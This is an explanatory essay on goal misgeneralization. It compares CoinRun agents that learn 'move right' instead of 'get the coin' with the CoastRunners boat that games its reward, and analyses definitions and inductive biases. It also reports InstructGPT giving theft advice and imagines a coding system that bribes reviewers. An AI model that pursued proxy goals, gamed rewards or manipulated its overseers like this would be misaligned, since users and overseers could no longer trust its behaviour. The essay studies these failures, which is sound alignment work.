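# Is goal misgeneralization a specification failure if inductive biases count as specified?

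## CoinRun and the distinction it is used to illustrate

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not want, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. The best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and a rule called the reward function gives it a numerical score for what it does. An optimizer adjusts the program to raise that score. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

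Whether goal misgeneralization is a specification failure depends on what has to be "correct" in that definition. The designer writes a reward function but also chooses a neural network, an optimizer and a set of training situations, all of which affect the goal the system learns. If only the reward function counts as the specification, goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is perfect, but if the other choices count too, it starts to look like another kind of specification failure. The usual example is CoinRun, a small platform game.

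### The experiment

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents do on levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and a level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. The game generates each level from a number, so researchers can train agents on as many levels as they like and keep others for testing.

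In this original setup, the coin is also at the far right in the test levels. An agent that had learned to collect coins would therefore get the same score as one that had learned to run to the right, even though the benchmark was built to measure generalization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random accessible spot. This change is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. The rest of the setup was ordinary for its time. They trained a convolutional neural network on screen pixels for 200 million time steps, over 100,000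 levels, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization and the optimizer Adam.

On the training levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. On the test levels, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still getting over the obstacles on the way. This behaviour was consistent across ten training runs, each with a different random seed.

The intended goal, which is what the designer wants the system to pursue, was to get the coin. The policy instead pursued a proxy goal, something like "move right", that agrees with the intended goal on the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. Further experiments on the same agent addressed whether the proxy was moving right or reaching the wall. "Goal" here describes behaviour. The agent acts as though it were trying to get to the end of the level, but Langosco and colleagues do not claim that the network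 contains and uses an explicit objective. An earlier version of their paper called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", a name that still appears in older discussions.

*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study with the same game, explains why correct feedback did not prevent this. On levels with the coin at the right, "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent reward functions, so any run that succeeds by one succeeds by the other. The agent could have trained on ten times as many such levels without receiving a single reward that favoured the coin over the direction. The rewards it did receive were all correct, but they fitted both goals.

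The definition also requires that the agent remain competent. If the agent had started walking into monsters once the coin moved, researchers would have called it a capability failure. Capability failures are more familiar and usually less worrying, since a system that has lost its skills can do only limited harm on purpose. A low test score alone does not distinguish a capability failure from goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies how to prevent goal misgeneralization in similar games, checks for the difference by also scoring each policy on the proxy goal, which training never used, and by looking at performance on levels where the two goals agree. A policy that scores badly on the true reward but well on the proxy has kept its skills and is using them to pursue the wrong goal.

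### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents on mixed levels, in which the chance of a randomly placed coin ranged from 0 to 20 percent. At 2 percent, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, the agents already generalized far better, and more randomization helped further. This is probably because an agent that runs straight to the end mostly gets no reward on those levels, so the rewards favour getting the coin over reaching the end. All of these runs use the same reward function, 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and differ only in their levels.

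An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would capture a coin it could not see, which gives the failure rate to expect from a policy that ignores the coin. Their agent failed less often than that, even when every training coin had been at the right-hand end. The usual summary of the experiment, that the agent "ignores the coin", is therefore probably a little too strong for this agent, and the coin may have weakly attracted it. The paper does not explain the gap.

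A replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), gave a cleaner result. They used a different algorithm and a network with memory, and trained agents on just under 100 million levels. They averaged over 10 random seeds and evaluated each trained agent on 1,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at a level). The agent trained with the coin fixed at the end earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. The difference in algorithm or network could explain why the two teams disagree about the baseline, but they agree on the main finding. The project's website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos of the failure, in which the agent dodges the monsters and misses the coin, and the episode times out with zero reward. The site labels these videos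 as cherry-picked and shows randomly selected ones beside them.

Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position in every level, but only within a limited stretch, rather than scattering it freely in a small share of the levels. Spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of a level's length was enough for the trained agent to collect coins anywhere in the level. The positions seem to have gone in steps of 10 percent, in which case the agent had met coins at only three distances along the level, all near the end.

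I think readers will at first find this result more interesting than the 2 percent one, because the training levels did not cover the test situations. In training, the coin was never in the left four fifths of a level. A little variation in its position was still enough for the agent to learn the intended goal rather than the other one, and the agent pursued that goal even when the coin was somewhere it had never been in training.

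This remedy worked less easily in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to head for the corner. Generalization improved as they placed the cheese in a gradually wider region around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the game. In both this game and CoinRun, the experimenters knew in advance which feature to vary because they had set up the misleading correlation themselves. For Shah and colleagues, the core difficulty with this remedy is that a developer has to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment.

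### CoastRunners, where the reward was wrong

Discussions of CoinRun often compare it with an older case in which an agent also did something competent and unwanted, but for a different reason. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game does not directly reward progress around the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that using the score this way was standard when training agents on games of this sort.

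The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the boat as one example of specification gaming, which means scoring highly on a reward function that fails to express what the designer wanted. In their analysis, the points for targets changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles earned the most reward. No amount of extra training would have fixed that, and a better learner might well have circled more efficiently. The fault is a misspecification, because the reward function the designer supplied was wrong.

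The easiest way to tell the two cases apart is to look at the reward while the agent misbehaves. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent that fails because its reward was misspecified still scores highly on the reward function, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. The boat outscored human players, while the CoinRun agent that missed its coin received no reward.

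The cases also differ in when the problem appears and how it can be fixed. The boat went in circles in the game it had trained on, where anyone watching could see it, while the CoinRun agent looked perfect until someone moved the coin. OpenAI's suggestions for cases like the boat include learning from human demonstrations and adding human feedback, which change what the agent learns to aim for by replacing the source of the reward or doing without a reward. The CoinRun fix kept the same reward function and changed the position of the coin in some of the training levels.

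Researchers usually describe this contrast as one between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designer wants. CoastRunners is a failure of outer alignment, because the objective gave points for hitting targets when the designers wanted the boat to race. Inner alignment is the match between the learned goal and the training objective. CoinRun is a failure of inner alignment, because the objective was to get the coin but the policy learned to move to the right. Shah and colleagues attribute outer failures to misspecification and inner failures to underspecification, where what the designer supplied is correct but incomplete, so it fits several different solutions.

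### Was the specification correct?

Taken alone, CoinRun's reward function is hard to fault. The designer wanted the agent to get the coin, and the agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for anything else. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) use "correct" in this sense when they write, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, that goal misgeneralization can occur in a system trained with a correct specification.

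But an agent learns from rewards on particular levels, not from a reward function in the abstract, and somebody chose levels with the coin always at the right. Two goals fit the rewards on those levels, and the network and training algorithm determined which one the agent learned. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system reach one solution rather than another that the training data support equally well. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the inductive biases favour a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. The designer also chose the network and algorithm that carry those biases, though perhaps without thinking of them as a way of stating a goal.

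Usage in the field does not settle what to call these choices. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately use "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the choice of training environment along with the reward. By that usage, a set of levels with every coin in the same place looks like a flaw in the specification, which makes CoinRun more like the boat example. Yet Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton co-wrote both that post and the later one that calls the specification correct. Langosco and colleagues also call the CoinRun reward correct, but after a second maze experiment they remark that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify" the behaviour they intended outside the training distribution. That wording suggests that specification includes more than the reward.

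More recent work has partly shifted its focus from the reward to the whole process that produces an agent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each on more than 250 environments outside its training distribution, and examines whether a developer who knows the pipeline can predict what an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar environment. A developer who could make such predictions would have much more control over the goal than the reward function alone provides.

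"Specification" can be read narrowly, as the reward function alone, or widely, as the reward function, the training data and the inductive biases together. The designer of CoinRun wrote a correct reward, so the specification was correct on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, its correctness also depends on the network, optimizer and levels, which the designer also chose.

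## What the standard definitions mean by a correct specification

The two standard definitions of goal misgeneralization, by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, both date from 2022. Both allow the failure to happen under a correct reward, but neither includes a test of whether the reward is correct. They assume the training reward is what the designer wanted, and identify the failure by whether the agent is still competent and what it seems to be pursuing. This leaves the meaning of "correct" open, and researchers use the word in two ways that can lead to opposite verdicts on the same network.

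### Low reward from a goal-directed agent

Langosco and colleagues begin with an agent that learns to maximize a reward function $R$, which depends on the state, the action and the next state. Some aspect of the environment then changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

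To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through. One explanation is that the trajectory came from an "agent" in a strict sense, something that pursues a goal. The other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it. An observer does not know in advance which goal or which rule to look for, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

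$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, and the two $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities over candidate reward functions $R$ and candidate devices $d$. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that the device $d$ would. The sums are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. The device term is easy to compute by running the device in the environment. Computing the agent term requires assuming how reliably an agent pursues its goal. A common assumption is that the probability is proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

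A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces in the changed environment. The same quantities give a guess at the policy's goal, since the posterior probability of a candidate goal $R$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld, a 20-by-20 board on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely beforehand. They generated four kinds of trajectory by rule, each imitating a kind of policy, instead of training a policy. They then computed both mixtures. In the two middle columns of figures below, a lower number means a better explanation.

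| Imitated policy | Rule for the trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal has moved; shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | The start has moved; random steps, unless they happen to cross the memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
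| Robust | The goal has moved; shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula separates the misgeneralizing policy from the capability failure, as Langosco and colleagues had hoped. But the robust policy also scores 0.9999, as it should, because it pursues a goal too. Comparing the mixtures just separates coherent behaviour from incoherent behaviour. Only the other condition, that test reward is low, checks whether coherent behaviour aims at the right goal. That reward is $R$, which Langosco and colleagues stipulate is the intended objective.

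The check is also fairly easy to pass, since the trajectories were produced specifically for it. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method has limited practical use, because a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal and compared the agent's behaviour with it.

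They also leave "low" undefined. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls their definition semi-formal for this reason, and points out that Shah and colleagues give no reference value either, although two of their examples show a random policy for comparison. The choice of reference could matter because a CoinRun agent that runs past most coins and hits a few by accident falls far short of an optimal policy, yet might well collect more coins than a random policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the optimal policy as its reference and measures regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

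### A scoring function that stands for the intended goal

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, including ones that use no reinforcement learning. In their framework, training selects a function $f_\theta$ from a family of functions, such as those a neural network can compute with different weights $\theta$. A scoring function $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ measures how well the function does on the training data. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights.

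Defining *goal* misgeneralization also requires definitions of capabilities and goals. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a little extra training. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if, without any tuning, one can view the behaviour as doing that task well. This definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and, like Langosco and colleagues' definition, concerns only behaviour.

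Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. When choosing examples, Shah and colleagues also asked that the other goal be a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. Without a restriction like this, an observer could invent a goal to fit almost any behaviour.

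Langosco and colleagues' definition does not include the requirement about capabilities. Suppose the test levels of CoinRun put the coin on a ledge that the agent could not learn to reach without lengthy retraining, and the agent ran to the end of the level as usual. Its reward would be low but its behaviour would still be goal-directed, so their definition would apply. Shah and colleagues would classify this as a capability failure, since the agent could not have got the coin anyway.

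The role of correctness is clearest in a toy case in their appendix, which has no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night that reproduce her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and one stop bothers her more than a night flight or one unit of cost. In the first training example, she takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. In the second, she again takes a non-stop night flight, now costing 8, over the same two kinds of flight costing 5 and 7.

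The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Both examples mainly show that Alice avoids stops. Suppose the assistant must then choose between a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8. Alice's weights score them −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights score them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight, which is more expensive and at the wrong time.

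The scoring function in this example is

$$s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x) = f^*(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a list of available flights and $f^*$ is the intended function, the one that always picks the flight Alice would pick. The score is the share of lists on which the assistant agrees with her. It cannot be wrong, because Alice's wishes are already written into it as $f^*$. The general definition works the same way. It speaks of the intended goal as the one "given by" $s$, so a scoring function that failed to express the designer's intentions would simply redefine them. Shah and colleagues deal with that danger separately, advising developers to make sure of a good scoring function first, to avoid specification gaming, before they try to prevent goal misgeneralization.

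The notation also favours the narrow reading of "specification", in which only the reward function counts. Shah and colleagues equate the specification with $s$. The training data are an input to $s$, and the network is represented by the family of functions. The inductive biases have no symbol, and the paper brings them in only to explain why training found one function rather than another. This doesn't show that the narrow reading is right, but it explains why a specification can be correct in this framework while the data and the biases produce the wrong goal.

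### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Shah and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with specification gaming using three objectives borrowed from Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team (2018). The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical description of good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they use to build the system. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system does.

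Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the same scheme to policymakers using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves once deployed.

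Specification gaming, as in CoastRunners, is then a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives agree, and only the behaviour departs from them. Shah and colleagues add the qualification that a system has no single revealed objective. For example, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits two objectives in training but only one of them on the test levels.

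Rudner and Toner apply a somewhat different standard to the design specification. They describe the difficulty as finding one that leads to the intended outcomes, so that the revealed specification matches the ideal one. By that standard, a reward function could perfectly capture what the designer wants and still be a poor design specification if an agent trained on it learned to run past coins. Rudner and Toner do not draw this conclusion about cases like CoinRun. They also note in an endnote that "specification" can refer to other parts of designing and training a system, such as the choice of model, but they leave those uses out.

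Papers also differ in how they use "misspecification" and "underspecification". Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to underspecified feedback rather than incorrect feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead attributes many cases of goal *misspecification* to underspecification, and goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data.

The scheme also depends on what counts as the blueprint. The objective "actually used" to build CoinRun's agent could be the reward rule in the program, which covers every position the coin might have. It could also be the set of rewards the agent received under that rule during training, all of which came from levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

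### Correct everywhere, or correct on the training data

These two ideas of the blueprint correspond to two senses of "correct". A reward function is correct everywhere if it rewards what the designer wants in every situation that could arise, including ones the agent never meets in training. It is correct on the training data if it does so in the situations the agent meets in training. A reward function can be correct on the training data without being correct everywhere.

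*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states the broader requirement explicitly. It calls CoinRun's goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. This claim is about the reward rule, and it would be false if the rule rewarded something else on levels nobody had generated yet.

Shah and colleagues use both senses. They write in their introduction that the system's goal can agree with the specification during training and differ from it at deployment, which only makes sense if the specification covers deployment. Later they explain specification gaming as incorrect *feedback*, which is what the system received. But they add in brackets that the optimal behaviour for the scoring function is undesirable, and that depends on the whole function. In their summary for DeepMind's website, they refer to a specification that only rewards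 intended behaviour, which could be meant in either sense.

Shah and colleagues doubt only one of their examples, because whether it is goal misgeneralization depends on the feedback given during training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so that "provide an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred harmful answers to refusals. Shah and colleagues say that if they did, this would not be goal misgeneralization. An InstructGPT author guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some raters favouring them and others not, and Shah and colleagues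 leave the classification open.

### Two rewards that train the same network

The two senses agree in most examples and differ only in artificial cases. Suppose a designer wants an agent to get the coin in CoinRun and has two possible reward functions. The coin reward gives 10 when the character touches the coin. The cell reward gives 10 when the character reaches the cell at the right-hand end where the coin always sits in training. Everything else is the same, including the network, optimizer, levels and random seed, and a level ends when the agent receives the reward.

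Both training runs start with the same weights and the same random numbers, so the character makes the same moves in the first batch of levels. On these levels, the character touches the coin exactly when it reaches the cell, so both reward functions give a reward of 10 at the same moments and 0 the rest of the time. The optimizer therefore makes the same changes to the weights in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later batch. Unless the hardware introduces small differences in rounding, the two runs end with identical networks.

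Suppose the coin is then moved. Both agents, which are identical, run past it to the end of the level. Under the coin reward they receive nothing for this, so test reward is low and the behavior meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Under the cell reward they receive 10, so test reward is high and the definition does not apply. This second case is misspecification, because the designer wanted the coin and wrote a reward for something else. The agent and device mixtures cannot distinguish the two cases, because the trajectories are the same.

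Shah and colleagues' definition gives an odder result when applied literally. If the scoring function is the cell reward, then the intended goal "given by" it is to reach the cell. The agent does that, so there is no failure under this definition. It is a failure only under the scheme of three objectives, as a gap between what the designers wanted (the wish) and what they specified (the blueprint).

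Langosco and colleagues observe in a footnote that misspecification can produce failures similar to goal misgeneralization when the designer specifies a proxy that works well in training and fails elsewhere. In the cell reward example, the two failures are identical. Langosco and colleagues also compare goal misgeneralization with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The observer may be unable to choose between two reward functions that differ in general but make the same behaviour optimal in every situation observed. Similarly, someone with a complete record of every action and reward in the CoinRun training run could not tell which of the two reward functions the designer had written.

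It seems strange to classify a network's failure by a difference between two reward functions that had no effect on the network. Alignment researchers have raised this objection in informal online discussion, arguing that a reward in a situation that never came up in training has no causal influence on the final model. Shah and colleagues' account of training supports this premise. In their framework, the training dataset consists of the inputs over which the algorithm computes losses and gradients. For many reinforcement-learning algorithms, these are records of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. A reward that appears in none of these records doesn't change the network's weights. For example, if the designer added a line of code that gave a reward of 1,000 for jumping into a saw whenever the coin was in the middle of the level, the reward function would be badly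 wrong, but training on the original levels would still produce the same network.

People who find this persuasive should require only that the reward be correct on the training data. Both versions of the example then count as goal misgeneralization, since neither reward function rewarded the wrong thing during training. One drawback is that the cell reward then counts as correct, even though anyone reading the program could see that it rewards the wrong thing. Another is that Langosco and colleagues' definition needs the reward function to give meaningful values on test levels, which this requirement doesn't guarantee. One would have to judge the agent's test performance directly by what the designer wanted.

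### Why the unused part of a reward function might still count

The best defence of requiring correctness everywhere is that a programmed reward has a definite value everywhere. To find out what reward CoinRun would give for a coin in the middle of a level, an experimenter can put the coin there and run the program, which is how Langosco and colleagues measured test reward. The two reward functions in the example are different rules even if one training run never exposes the difference.

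The unused values also start to matter when the training levels change. Placing the coin at random in some of the levels worked for Langosco and colleagues because the coin reward gives points for finding the coin wherever it is. With the cell reward, the agent would still collect its 10 points at the end of the level and would learn nothing about coins from the new levels. So the label is somewhat informative about the repair, since both versions need new levels but the misspecified one also needs a new reward function. Replacing the cell reward with the coin reward and training again on the old levels would produce exactly the same network as before.

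The objection about causal influence is therefore compatible with this defence, because the unused values played no part in how the network came to have its goal but can still determine what would happen under different training. Calling CoinRun's reward correct is reasonable as a description of the rule the designer wrote, but it does not explain why the agent learned one goal rather than the other.

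The defence is much weaker when the rewards come from people. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that learns from programmers' comparisons of the code changes it proposes. It ends up pursuing the goal of getting humans to click "merge", and eventually bribes them. No bribes occurred in training, so nothing about the training settles whether a bribed approval would have counted as a reward. If we take the reward to be the programmers' honest judgement of the code, it was correct and the system misgeneralized, but it was misspecified if we take it to be the click.

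In Shah and colleagues' story, as in much actual training on human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people will prefer. This does restore a definite value for every situation, since the reward model outputs a number even for a bribed approval. But no designer wrote that number down, and where the raters never compared anything similar, it depends on how the reward model generalizes, and so on its own inductive biases.

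## How inductive biases decide between goals that fit the training data

In CoinRun, two goals fitted the rewards equally well, and the inductive bias of the training process determined which one the agent learned. Even a better learner would need some inductive bias, because without any it could not generalize at all.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs a bias to generalize beyond its training examples. He used "bias" to mean any basis, other than consistency with those examples, for preferring one generalization to another. Suppose an agent trained on CoinRun faces 20 new levels, and on each it can either go for the coin or run to the end. It could follow any of $2^{20}$, or about a million, patterns of behavior across those levels. The training data don't include these levels, so they rule out none of the patterns.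 On any one level, exactly half of the patterns go for the coin, so a learner that gave every pattern equal weight would have no more reason to go for the coin than for the end, even after a billion training levels.

To do better than guessing, the learner has to favour some patterns over others, for example by treating similar levels alike. But a level with its coin in the middle resembles the training levels in two ways, because it has a coin and a right-hand end. The training data cannot determine which similarity matters more.

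David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in the 1990s, shows that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases they have not seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this hardly restricts machine learning in practice. Almost all possible labellings are patternless, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the labelling itself. Real problems have a lot of structure in common, and the paper argues that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. This is a good reason to expect neural networks to be accurate, but a much weaker reason to expect them to learn the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" are both simple, structured rules, so a general preference for structure does not obviously favour the one the designer had in mind.

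Inductive biases come from several parts of the training process. The architecture makes some functions easier to represent than others. The input encoding determines how large each feature is in the network's numerical input. The initialization sets the starting weights, and the optimizer determines how they change. Pretraining on another task or other data replaces a random start with weights that reflect what the system learned from it.

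Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may use features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour, or it may be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

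### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to separate the contribution of the data from that of the bias. For a goal $g$ and training data $D$,

$$\log p(g \mid D) = \log p(D \mid g) + \log p(g) + \text{constant}$$

The prior $p(g)$ is how probable the goal was before any data, and here it stands for the inductive bias. The likelihood $p(D \mid g)$ measures how well the goal fits the data, and the posterior $p(g \mid D)$ combines the two. The constant is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

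$$\log \frac{p(\text{coin} \mid D)}{p(\text{end} \mid D)} = \log \frac{p(D \mid \text{coin})}{p(D \mid \text{end})} + \log \frac{p(\text{coin})}{p(\text{end})}$$

If every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, the two goals fit the data equally well and the first term on the right is zero. Training then leaves the odds unchanged, however many levels it uses.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 9 against the coin goal, and the designer adds levels on which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If what happens on each of these levels is twice as probable when the coin is the goal, ten levels multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to about 114 to 1 in favour of the coin. Four levels would be enough to make the coin goal more likely, at 16 to 9. If the prior odds had been 1 to 9,000, it would have taken fourteen. More data can therefore offset a stronger bias, and in this example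 a bias a thousand times as strong requires only about ten more levels.

The figures are invented, and a likelihood ratio of 2 is weak. Without noise, a single level on which the agent reached the end and got nothing would rule out the end as the goal. A weak ratio allows for complications such as an agent touching the coin by accident on its way to the end. Gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule, so we can't use this calculation to predict how many mixed levels a real CoinRun agent needs. But it explains why a small share of informative levels can matter more than many uninformative ones, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 percent of their levels.

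The prior odds are harder to determine for a neural network. One guess, from the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, is that training favours goals that take fewer parameters to encode. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface, while fixing two leaves a line. Similarly, a simple goal should leave more of a network's weights free to vary, so the networks that pursue it fill a higher-dimensional region, and gradient descent is more likely to end up there.

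The post presents this as an untested intuition. Its application to CoinRun is also a little skewed, because it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal is obviously more complex, but the designer only wanted the agent to get the coin. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since an agent can run to the right while paying hardly any attention to where things are. One commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how much room each solution takes up. On this view, the outcome depends mainly on which behaviour the gradients strengthen fastest from a small random start.

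### One training example and two features

A very small model is enough to see how this works. It has two inputs, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. It multiplies each input by a weight, and the sum of the two products is its prediction of the reward. The training data consist of a single example in which the coin input is 1, the right-end input is 3 and the target is 1. Any weights that satisfy

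$$w_{\text{coin}} + 3\,w_{\text{end}} = 1$$

fit this example perfectly. The weights (1, 0) rely only on the coin and the weights (0, 1/3) rely only on the right end, and there are infinitely many mixtures in between.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so every step moves the right-end weight three times as far as the coin weight. Starting from zero, the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 until the error disappears at (0.1, 0.3). The model then predicts a reward of 0.1 for a coin with no right end and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for a right end with no coin.

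If the designer records the right end as 1/3 instead of 3, the input carries the same information, but gradient descent from zero now finds the weights (0.9, 0.3), so the coin supplies 0.9 of the output. The loss is zero in both cases. Changing the unit for one input has moved the model from relying mostly on the proxy to relying mostly on the coin.

Changing the starting point or the optimizer also changes the solution. Adam, the optimizer that Langosco and colleagues used, divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In this model, that cancels the larger input's advantage, so both weights grow at the same rate (ignoring a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero).

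| Training set-up | Final weights | Supplied by the coin | Supplied by the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, right end recorded as 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, right end recorded as 1/3 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient descent from (0.8, 0), right end recorded as 3 | (0.82, 0.06) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Adam from zero, right end recorded as 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

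The third row is a crude illustration of pretraining. A model that already relies on the coin makes only a small error on the new example, so training has little error left to reduce by using the right end. The architecture also matters, because a model without an input for the right end would have had to use the coin.

All these differences disappear if the designer adds a second example with a coin, no right end and a target of 1. The bias affects the result only when more than one set of weights fits the data, and only (1, 0) fits both examples. Gradient descent will reach those weights from any starting point and with either encoding, given enough steps.

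Real agents are of course much more complicated, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* fits a model of the same form to them. Its agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. The experimenters then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Their model gives an object with features $\phi$ the value $\phi \cdot Sw$, where $w$ is a list of ten numbers that training changes and $S$ is a "saliency matrix" that determines how quickly each feature gains value. Training on a goal $\phi^{(g)}$ raises that goal's value to a fixed level, $1/\tau$. Starting from zero, another object $\phi'$ ends up with the value

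$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}$$

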